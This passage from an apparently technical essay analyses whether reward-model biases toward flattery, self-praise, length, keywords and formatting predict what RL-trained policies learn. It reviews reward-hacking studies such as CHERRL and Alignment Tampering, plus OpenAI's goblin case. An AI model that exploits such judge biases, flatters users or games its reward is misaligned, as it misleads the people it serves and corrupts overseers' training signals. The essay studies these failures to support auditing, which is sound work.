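Reber and colleagues plot the three averages for complexity, helpfulness, length and sentiment on several reward models, and point to helpfulness as a case where the averages differ. The charts have no printed values, so the paper doesn't give the exact size of these differences.

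The ATU may seem closest to what happens in training. A policy that rarely flatters can become flattering only by adding compliments to responses that lack them, and the ATU, computed on the policy's own responses, is the average change in reward from doing so. The ATT measures the effect of compliments the policy already gives.

But training makes some of the sampled responses more likely, whereas this argument treats it as editing finished responses. Under weak optimization, the attribute's frequency on each prompt changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is now the frequency on that prompt. Suppose the attribute effect is the same for every response to a prompt, and responses with and without the attribute are otherwise alike. The reward gap then equals the effect, and the averages differ only in how they weight the prompts. The ATT weights each prompt by p, the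 ATU by 1 − p, and the ATE weights them all equally. If the attribute is rare on every prompt, p(1 − p) is close to p, so the ATT is the best guide to the change. If the attribute is nearly universal, the ATU is the best guide.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for feedback on the user's writing and half ask for facts. The policy flatters on 20% of the feedback prompts, where flattery adds 1 to the reward, and on 2% of the factual prompts, where it subtracts 1. The ATE is zero, the ATT is +0.82 and the ATU is −0.10. At λ = 1, the optimal policy flatters on 40% of the feedback prompts and 0.7% of the factual ones, which raises the overall frequency from 11% to 21%. The overall frequency approaches 50% as λ grows. The ATT correctly predicts an increase, while the ATU predicts a decrease and the ATE predicts no change.

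The ATU is the right average when a policy adds an attribute indiscriminately. If the policy began adding a compliment to a random selection of the responses that lacked one, the reward for those responses would change by the ATU on average, which in the example is a loss. Because a policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, training could produce such a habit, as it may have done in the early policies of Bai and colleagues, which recommended therapy for any displeasure. The relevant average therefore depends on whether a policy learns an attribute selectively or indiscriminately, which none of the three averages predicts.

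The ATE, ATT and ATU can also all predict the wrong direction of change if the policy's flattering responses differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose that 90% of its responses to a prompt are thorough and plain and score 2. Another 9.9% are thin and flattering and score 1.5, and 0.1% are thorough and flattering and score 2.5. A compliment adds 0.5 to any response's score, so the ATE, ATT and ATU are all 0.5. The reward gap is −0.49, because nearly all the flattering responses are thin. The frequency of flattery falls from 10% to 6.4% at λ = 1 and 2.2% at λ = 5, then rises to 14% at λ = 10 and 96% at λ = 20.

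In this example the reward gap predicts the initial outcome and the average effect predicts the eventual one. Optimization first discards the thin responses, most of which flatter, and only later favours the rare responses that are both thorough and flattering. If the policy never wrote any of those, reweighting its responses could not make them common. Actual training might make them common sooner than the formula suggests if the policy learns to flatter independently of what else it writes, but the average effect doesn't show whether it will.

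The ATU is also hard to measure when it is unclear what counts as lacking the attribute. One response in the paper's sentiment data is labeled negative even though it calls bouillabaisse a "great example of a seafood soup", and it scores 0.100. GPT-4o's more positive rewrite, which calls the soup wonderful, scores 0.102. The second rewrite, which calls it disappointing, scores 0.051. RATE therefore estimates an effect of 0.052, but if the policy didn't give an enthusiastic answer, it would more likely write something like the original, which scores only 0.002 less than the positive rewrite. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment is poorly defined for neutral text. Flattery could have the same problem if the rewriter makes a response rude when asked to make it less flattering.

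### Audits of current reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to audit length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took responses from GPT-4o, rewrote them to amplify one attribute, and then rewrote the results to remove it. Their pairs therefore concern responses that originally had little of the attribute, as the ATU does. But the responses came from GPT-4o, and the researchers did not report an average difference in reward.

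They reported skew and a miscalibration rate instead. Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the attribute. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the judge's choice differs from the majority of three human raters. Neither uses the size of the reward differences, which the optimal policy depends on.

Skew and miscalibration can also give different impressions. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to that of the human raters, but the models still disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%, so despite the similar overall rates, the models matched the human majority only a little more often than chance. Averaged over all five attributes, miscalibration was 39.4%.

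Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each attribute with the preferences of humans and models on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for the reward models. To look for the source of the models' preferences, they examined 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one of two responses used a list, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models may have learned to favour these attributes from such imbalances, but the analysis shows only that the imbalances existed in the data.

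To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on extra comparisons in which the rejected response contained the unwanted attribute. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and it improved most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the original models had no excess preference to correct. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. The researchers did not train a policy with either the original or the corrected reward models, so they did not test whether a lower skew leads to less jargon in a trained policy.

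Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, each averaging under 200 words, and a longer version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. If length had no effect, a reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long.

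The uncertainty test measured how much less often the reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" was added before the correct answer. The sycophancy test measured how often the reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, using only questions that the model ranked correctly without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Chooses correct answer, concise | Chooses correct answer, verbose | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged (points) | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
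| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

The older model rewards verbosity and the four newer ones penalize it. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers' efforts to remove length bias from the training data. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias found in one generation of reward models has the same sign in the next.

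A small language model expanded the correct answers in a single rewrite, which may have introduced errors or awkward explanations that could account for some of the apparent penalty for length. The hedging phrase is a cleaner test because the rest of the answer stays the same. The effect of hedging still depended heavily on the questions. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same wrong answer stated directly on 5.6% of the mathematics questions, but on 62.6% of the questions from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

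Two measurements of how length affects the same reward model can disagree in sign. Skywork-Llama-8B chose correct mathematics answers less often when they were verbose, but across the responses in RewardBench 2 its reward had a correlation of 0.267 with length. The longer responses in RewardBench 2 may have been better, or length may have a different effect outside mathematics. An auditor would forecast longer responses from the correlation and shorter ones from the mathematics result, and which forecast is correct would depend on the policy and its prompts.

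Fein and colleagues also found associations that an auditor working from a list of known attributes might miss. Rewards were correlated with how characteristic a response was of particular language models, compared with others. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The researchers did not rewrite responses in another model's style, so these figures do not separate the effect of style from that of quality.

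The study did not examine how much RLHF transfers any of these biases to a policy, but it notes that the base policy, training algorithm and sampling method may all matter. It also warns that a correction that removes a correlation in data pooled across prompts may not work when best-of-N selects among responses to a single prompt.

### Fixed test sets and optimized policies

The idea that policies inherit biases from preference data predates these audits. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) found correlations between response length and preference labels. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that preference models often favour agreeing with the user over being correct. Fein and colleagues cite both papers when discussing biases in trained language models, and call reward hacking a potential source of those biases. If a language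 model shares a reward model's bias, that suggests but doesn't prove that training on the reward caused it, because the language model may already have had the bias. A stronger test would measure the biases of several reward models in advance, optimize a policy against each, and check whether the measurements predict how the policies differ.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran such a test for accuracy, the usual score for reward models. Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model prefers the better response. Like the average effect, it is an average over a fixed set of responses, but it is not an attribute effect because it doesn't show which features of the text cause the errors.

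The researchers trained ten reward models from one language model, using preference data in which they had flipped a different share of the labels each time. They then treated one of the ten as the true reward and the other nine as proxies for it, and repeated this with each model in turn, which gave 90 pairs. They optimized a policy against every model by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair they calculated

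(gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy) / (gain in true reward from optimizing the true reward itself).

A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing. Shortfalls from this are what the researchers call policy regret.

Accuracy predicted the outcome moderately well for best-of-N (Pearson correlation 0.75, rank correlation 0.75) and less well for PPO (0.64 and 0.61). Differences in accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variance in the outcome under best-of-N and 41% under PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. The conditions were also favourable to accuracy as a predictor, because the ten reward models differed mainly in the number of random errors in their training labels. Accuracy may be a poorer guide when reward models differ in systematic ways, such as when one rewards length and another rewards flattery.

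Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's responses, which came from various models, with responses from the model they were going to optimize. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, a gain smaller than the reported uncertainty. In this experiment, an auditor would have seen no clear improvement from using the base policy's text. Wen and colleagues did not test text from partly optimized policies, which could be more informative if the policy's writing changes a lot in training.

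The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middling and a poor response under best-of-N, and on pairs of a very good and a middling response under PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which moves the policy toward responses with high true reward, so errors among those responses matter more. This fits the mathematical result that strong optimization depends on the upper tail of the rewards. It suggests that an auditor who expects strong optimization should measure attribute effects on high-scoring responses, though the experiment tested this only for accuracy.

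Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the total number of responses was fixed, having more responses per prompt was generally more useful than having more prompts.

The choice of prompts made a larger difference, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-N outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15, lower than for any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one type of prompt affects behaviour on others, which can't happen with best-of-N because it chooses a response to each prompt separately. If they are right, even an accurate measurement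 on the relevant prompts can fail to predict what a trained policy will do on them.

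## Attributes with equal effects that are exploited unequally

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave four attributes the same bonus, then trained policies to see which attributes they would exploit. Because the experiments set each attribute's effect directly, they did not have to estimate it by rewriting responses.

### Four attributes with the same bonus

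The experiments use an environment called CHERRL, which has two judges, both the language model Qwen3.5-27B. A clean judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A biased judge only checks whether the response has a particular attribute, which adds 0.5 to the reward if present. To validate the clean judge, two of the researchers used the same rubrics to score responses from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

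The four attributes were lexical (a favoured word or phrase, such as "empower" or "feel free"), tone (a warm or reassuring closing), self-praise, and format (a rigid three-part structure). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. The four attributes and two datasets gave eight settings.

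The researchers counted exploitation as having begun when the average reward exceeded the average clean score by roughly 0.1 and the attribute appeared in roughly a fifth of the highest-scoring responses. Each response with the attribute receives a bonus of 0.5, so a difference of 0.1 means that a fifth of all responses receive it. The researchers tried 12 combinations of exact thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

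They also measured how the attribute related to quality over the first 60 steps of training. Their odds ratio is the odds of finding the attribute in responses that the clean judge scored above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in the others. A ratio below 1 means the attribute was more common in poor responses.

| Setting | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
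| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Tone, HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Lexical, VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Tone, VerInstruct | – | none | – |
| Format, HealthBench | – | none | – |

Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one of the eight settings and never began in two. An auditor who knew only the size of the bonus would have made the same forecast for all eight.

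Policies exploited self-praise last, but it lowered their benchmark scores the most, so an attribute that is exploited late isn't necessarily harmless. After training on HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on that benchmark, while the one rewarded for tone scored 43.2 and one trained without any bonus scored 47.4. On an instruction-following benchmark, the VerInstruct policies scored 23.7 with the self-praise bonus, 27.3 with the lexical or format bonus, and 33.3 without one.

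### What six onsets can establish

CHERRL claims, based on these six onsets, that exploitation starts earlier for attributes more entangled with good answers. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset in the table is −0.83. If the six onsets were in random order, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that suggests because self-praise and the lexical attribute each account for two of the six runs, so the runs aren't independent. Without the self-praise runs, the correlation is only −0.4. The two settings without an onset can't be used to check the pattern because the published tables don't give their odds ratios.

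The odds ratio also could be calculated only after the first 60 steps of training. The policy began exploiting tone at step 68, so an auditor would have had almost no warning.

The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0:

| Setting | Bonus | Step at which 20% of responses have the attribute | Onset | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
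| Format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 171 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| | 0.5 | 171 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| | 1.0 | 169 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Lexical, HealthBench | 0.3 | 139 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| | 0.5 | 93 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | 1.0 | 80 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

They report that attributes with lower odds ratios consistently took longer to discover, whatever the bonus. Their results contradict this for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, where the lexical attribute had both the lower odds ratio and the earlier onset. If the ratio covers only the first 30 steps, the same is true for all three bonuses. The two settings use different datasets, so this comparison is only weak evidence against the pattern.

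The lexical attribute spread faster with a larger bonus, reaching 20% of responses at step 139 with the smallest bonus and step 80 with the largest. The size of the bonus made almost no difference to how fast format spread. The onsets for format come earlier with larger bonuses, but that may be an artefact. Unless the researchers rescaled their thresholds, a larger bonus produces the required difference in score when fewer responses have the attribute.

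Format also spread slowly. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses with every bonus, whereas the lexical attribute went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. The researchers say this is because format is harder to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each attribute in 300 trials, it succeeded 100% of the time for lexical, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and only 66% for format.

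Difficulty could explain why the format spread slowly, but it less clearly explains why tripling the bonus changed nothing. GRPO standardizes rewards, which weakens the effect of a larger bonus but doesn't remove it. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a quarter of the responses have the attribute, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 still roughly doubles the standardized reward gap. The format may have spread for a reason other than the bonus, for example because the clean judge scored structured answers higher. Measuring how often the policy trained without a bonus uses the format could settle this, but the tables give only that policy's benchmark scores.

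### Association with quality and starting frequency

Attributes that receive the same bonus can have different reward gaps. In CHERRL, the gap is the 0.5 bonus plus the average clean score of responses with the attribute minus that of responses without it. By the covariance formula, the gap determines whether the attribute initially becomes more common, and how quickly.

To see how much the association could matter, suppose that responses without the attribute succeed half the time and that success is worth one point. With an odds ratio of 0.53, responses with self-praise succeed 35% of the time, so their reward gap is about 0.35. With an odds ratio of 1.09, responses with the lexical attribute succeed 52% of the time, so their gap is 0.52. In Reflection AI's equation for GRPO, the time an attribute takes to reach a given frequency is inversely proportional to its standardized gap. If the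 spread of rewards is similar, self-praise should therefore take about 1.5 times as long as the lexical attribute, but on VerInstruct it took four times as long.

Starting frequency could account for the rest. By the same equation, an attribute that starts at 1% of responses takes about five and a half times as long to reach 20% as one that starts at 5%. The odds ratio doesn't capture this, because a rare attribute and a common one can have the same ratio. The CHERRL paper suggests that policies did not exploit tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench because these behaviours are rare there. Its tables don't list starting frequencies, so the experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from rarity and how much from the association with quality.

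A policy may rarely write something that it can easily write when asked. Qwen3-4B wrote a warm closing almost every time the researchers asked for one, yet it never learned to exploit tone on VerInstruct. Training can reward a warm closing only when the policy writes one, and presumably few instructions in that dataset call for one. An auditor therefore has to count how often the policy produces the attribute unprompted, not just test whether it can do so on request.

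Starting frequency is not a sufficient predictor either. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict the onset of reward hacking before training, found that a policy with a higher initial rate of hacking can take much longer to reach the point where hacking dominates. A policy that rarely hacks at first can also find an exploit and amplify it quickly. Even with the same initial policy, changing the curriculum, the learning rate or the number of responses sampled changed the onset markedly. These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who predicted the first exploited pattern from frequency and acceptance by the judge, because they ranked patterns within a run, where the policy and training recipe were the same. Starting frequency is probably more useful for ranking patterns within a run than for comparing different policies or predicting the step at which exploitation begins.

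The effects in CHERRL may not be equal. The bonus is the same for all four attributes, but the attributes may also change the clean judge's score. If self-praise lowers that score, its full effect is less than 0.5. The odds ratio can't distinguish this from self-praise merely appearing more often in poor answers. Rewriting responses to add or remove self-praise and scoring them with the clean judge alone would separate the two.

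### Attributes that spread without raising the reward

To see how far association alone can spread an attribute, suppose the reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and half of the base policy's responses are good. The attribute appears in 40% of the good responses and 10% of the bad ones, so 25% of all responses have it. Adding it to a response doesn't change the reward. But 80% of the responses with the attribute are good, compared with 40% of those without it, so the reward gap is 0.4.

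At λ = 2, optimization multiplies the weight of every good response by e² ≈ 7.39. The attribute's new frequency is

(0.5 · 0.4 · 7.39 + 0.5 · 0.1) / (0.5 · 7.39 + 0.5) = 36%.

As λ grows, bad responses disappear and the attribute's frequency approaches 40%, its level among good responses. It can't go higher because the reward doesn't favour good responses with the attribute over good responses without it. An attribute that itself affects the reward has no such ceiling. The table shows the results of varying effect and association separately, with the attribute's frequency always starting at 25%.

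| Attribute effect | Share of good / bad responses with the attribute | Reward gap | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% / 10% | 0.40 | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 25% / 25% | 0.40 | 43% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% / 10% | 0.90 | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% / 40% | 0.10 | 30% | 94% | 100% |
| −0.05 | 40% / 10% | 0.35 | 34% | 29% | 5% |

The first two attributes have the same reward gap, but the policy ends up using them at very different rates. The third and fourth have the same effect, as in CHERRL, and their rates differ greatly at λ = 2 but hardly at all at λ = 10. The last attribute slightly lowers the reward of any response that contains it. It becomes more common at first because it accompanies good answers, then declines as optimization begins to favor good answers without it over good answers with it.

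Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, created a real case of an attribute that becomes more common although reward models score it lower. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answers to prompts containing "can you". Some were accurate and safe and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while others were unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. As a result, a pointless keyword correlated with quality in the fine-tuned model's answers.

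The researchers then scored responses with four public reward models that had no connection to this policy. To measure the effect of the keyword, they had GPT-4.1-mini write two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword and one without. The reward models preferred the version with the keyword in only 13 to 30% of pairs, so its effect was usually negative. On the policy's own responses the result was the opposite:

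| Reward model | Matched pairs: prefers keyword | Matched pairs: mean reward with / without | Policy's responses: mean reward with / without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | 3.18 / 7.70 | −6.34 / −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.07 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 8.96 / 10.53 | 6.43 / −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.75 / 3.11 | 2.44 / 1.42 |

In best-of-N sampling with each of these reward models, the keyword became more common as N rose from 1 to 16. The average effect on matched pairs would have predicted a decline for all four. The reward gap on the policy's own text correctly predicted the direction of the change each time.

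This is convincing evidence that association alone can spread an attribute under selection. The association was unusually strong, though, because the researchers deliberately lowered the quality of responses without the keyword. They also tested weaker associations: when responses with the keyword were only slightly better, its frequency rose from 11.0% to 33.2% at N = 16, and when they were no better, it did not rise. But in these tests they trained a new reward model on each policy's responses. Among the preference pairs for the weak association, 22.6% had the keyword only in the chosen response and 0.7% only in the rejected one. The reward model may have learned from this imbalance to reward the keyword, so these tests probably varied the keyword's effect on reward as well as the association.

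### What a policy carries over to new text

Under best-of-N and in the idealized formula, the keyword appears only in the answers that originally contained it. In actual training, a policy rewarded for good answers that mention "AI" may start to mention it in other answers too. In those answers the keyword no longer indicates quality, and it raises the reward only if the keyword itself increases the reward model's score. An attribute may therefore start to spread because it is associated with reward, but its causal effect should determine whether it keeps spreading. This is the best argument for using causal effects to predict what a trained policy will do.

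The Price equation from evolutionary biology separates these two processes by splitting the change in a population's average trait into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which corresponds to reweighting existing responses. The second accounts for differences between parents and their offspring, and would cover a policy that adds the keyword to new kinds of answers.

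Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a version of this equation for reinforcement learning. They use "trait hitchhiking" to mean the rise or fall of traits that the reward does not target, as training shifts probability from some responses to others. In models trained with GRPO, their estimates closely tracked the traits in sampled responses. This suggests that association remains important in actual training as well as under best-of-N. But the Price equation describes one round of change at a time, so an association measured before training could still predict the final result poorly.

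*Select and Improve* (2026) took models that could reason in more than one style and trained them on a mixture of evaluation and inversion problems. After training, the share of responses that used forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%. The models had learned to use each style where it worked best, but an observer who saw only the overall frequency might have concluded that the reward favoured forward reasoning in general.

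*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found less selective behaviour. Its training data often paired a superficial cue in the prompt with tasks that called for a search tool. When at least 80% of the examples with the cue were paired with the tool, the trained policy also searched on mathematics problems that contained the cue. At 70% or below, this largely disappeared. The researchers don't know whether the threshold would hold for other cues or larger training runs. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary reduced the unneeded searches to almost zero without lowering accuracy.

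Both results are consistent with the policy's behavior depending on the reward for the new text. Using the wrong reasoning style presumably led to wrong answers, so training corrected it. An unnecessary search may have barely lowered the reward until the researchers added a reward that discouraged it. Neither experiment varied the reward for an attribute independently of its association with quality, so this explanation is an inference.

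Hahm and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the reward model's preference from that of the policy's association between the keyword and quality. They tested policies without the association against reward models that rewarded the keyword. To do this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, trained reward models on the preference data from the manipulated policy, then optimized each fine-tuned model with PPO. The keyword's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama, measured at the checkpoint with the best response quality. For the original manipulated policy, which had both the association and a reward model that rewarded the keyword, it rose from 19.4% to 100%. They did not train a policy against the four reward models that penalized the keyword, which would have shown whether the association alone can sustain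 it in training.

An effect without an association therefore seems to spread an attribute, though much less than the two together. But an association may have been present. The researchers checked for one using best-of-N with SARM and found that the keyword became slightly rarer between N = 4 and N = 16. However, SARM gives lower scores to text with the keyword, which could hide a weak association with quality. The keyword was also more common at N = 4 than in the initial models of the PPO test (15.6% compared with 10.0% for Qwen, and 17.6% compared with 11.0% for Llama). If both tests used similar prompts, selection for quality had already made the keyword more common by N = 4.

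The same paper lets us compare forecasts across four reward models trained on data from the manipulated policy. One was a standard reward model, and the other three used methods intended to resist reward hacking. The researchers measured the keyword's effect on matched pairs, its reward gap on the policy's responses, and the highest frequency it reached during PPO training of the manipulated policy. The table divides the gap by the standard deviation of rewards because the models use different scales.

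| Reward model | Matched pairs: prefers keyword | Standardized reward gap | Highest frequency under PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WARM | 96.8% | 2.2 | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 2.3 | 59% |
| Standard | 76.9% | 2.2 | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 2.1 | 67% |

Both measurements correctly predict that the keyword will spread in all four cases, but neither ranks the sizes of the increases correctly. InfoRM favoured the keyword more often than the standard model did and had a slightly larger standardized gap, yet led to the smallest increase. The policies trained with InfoRM and RRM also improved less in quality, winning 64% and 70% of comparisons with the initial policy, while the one trained with WARM won more than 90%. They may have been optimized less effectively. If so, the size of the increase depended more on how far training progressed than on how strongly each reward model favoured the keyword.

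## Effects that are concentrated in certain prompts

A reward model may favour an attribute strongly on a few kinds of prompt and slightly penalize it on the rest. An auditor can detect this by measuring the conditional effect separately for each group of prompts g:

conditional effect in g = E[r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) | x in g].

The average effect weights the effect in each prompt group by that group's share of the audit, so a large effect in a small group can barely change the average.

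Suppose flattery lowers the reward by 0.05 on 97.5% of prompts and raises it by 2 on the other 2.5%. The average effect is 0.975 × (−0.05) + 0.025 × 2 = 0.00125, or practically zero. Suppose also that the base policy flatters 10% of the time on every prompt and that responses don't otherwise differ in reward. At λ = 1, optimization multiplies the odds of flattery by e² ≈ 7.39 on the prompts where flattery raises the reward, which increases its frequency there to 45%. On the other prompts, it multiplies the odds by about 0.95, and the frequency falls to 9.6%.

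| λ | Small group | Other prompts | All prompts | Share of all flattery found in the small group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 19% |
| 5 | 100% | 8.0% | 10.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 100% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 29% |

The overall frequency of flattery barely changes, roughly as the average effect predicts. A developer who monitored only that frequency during training would therefore not notice that the policy had begun to flatter nearly everyone in the small group.

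A correction based on averages can also leave the effect in place for some prompts. Shapira and colleagues warn that setting a separate penalty on agreement for each prompt would take too many resources at scale and might generalize poorly to new prompts. They suggest a single penalty for all prompts that convey a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing on average. In the example, a single penalty of 0.05 on flattery brings the overall frequency back to 10% at λ = 1, but the policy still flatters 44% of the time in the small group.

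### How reward models' preferences vary by prompt

Published audits have found preferences that exist only for some prompts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven formatting attributes on Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 prompts that asked how to do an everyday task, it also strongly favoured lists, a preference that an auditor using only the broad mixture would have missed.

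The researchers then searched for undesirable preferences separately within 20 topics. On questions about politics, they found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. This preference also appeared in most of the topics that call for plain conversational text. On questions about plausible but invented events, adding false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. The researchers wrote the list of topics themselves and generated the prompts with language models, so their results don't show how much real traffic these preferences affect.

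*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which a related Skywork model scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave systematically higher rewards when the prompt described a white or male person. If this increase is the same for every response to a prompt, it does not affect the optimal policy. But the model also gave higher rewards to responses tailored to the demographic detail in the prompt, which rewards the policy for treating people differently.

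*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt in image reward models. The difference in score between images of women and men was especially large for occupations such as nurse and handyman, and for prompts with words such as "meek" or "terrorist".

### OpenAI's goblins

None of these audits checked whether a preference carried over into a trained policy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces a habit of the company's deployed models to a reward that applied only to certain prompts.

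Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After that model's launch in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI had been investigating complaints that the model was overly familiar, and it checked these two words because a safety researcher had come across them. The increases didn't seem alarming then. The pattern grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

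ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model. The system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a wise mentor who undercuts pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

This concentration doesn't prove that a reward was responsible, because a playful system prompt might produce more goblins without any training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared the rewards of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

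OpenAI measured a reward gap within tasks, using text that its models wrote during training. It did not rewrite the outputs to remove the goblins, so the comparison can't show whether the words themselves raised the score or whether those outputs were more playful in other ways. OpenAI also made the comparison after the habit had become conspicuous, so it was not a forecast.

The post does not give the number of datasets, the size of the differences or the number of rewards compared. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets. If there were exactly 21 and each was equally likely to favour either kind of output, 16 or more would favour creature words about 1.3% of the time. That would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had picked this reward out of dozens. But the reward belonged to the same personality in which the mentions were concentrated, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

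OpenAI found the source by dividing responses by personality. An average over all prompts could have hidden it. If the Nerdy reward added 2 points for goblins on 2.5% of prompts and did not apply to the others, its average effect would be only 0.05 points.

### From the rewarded prompts to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so under the idealized formula, which treats each prompt separately, it should have had no effect on other prompts. But OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose over training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which for a rare word means nearly equal shifts in log-odds. The conditional effect helped explain where the habit came from, but the habit was not confined to the prompts where the reward applied.

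If mentions grew by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, they must have been much more common with it from the start. Most of the concentration shown by the 66.7% figure would then be due to the system prompt rather than the reward. This is tentative, because the figures for ChatGPT and the measurements during training may come from different models.

OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so other rewards may have contributed to the spread. The habit may also have spread through reused outputs, because developers sometimes use a model's own outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

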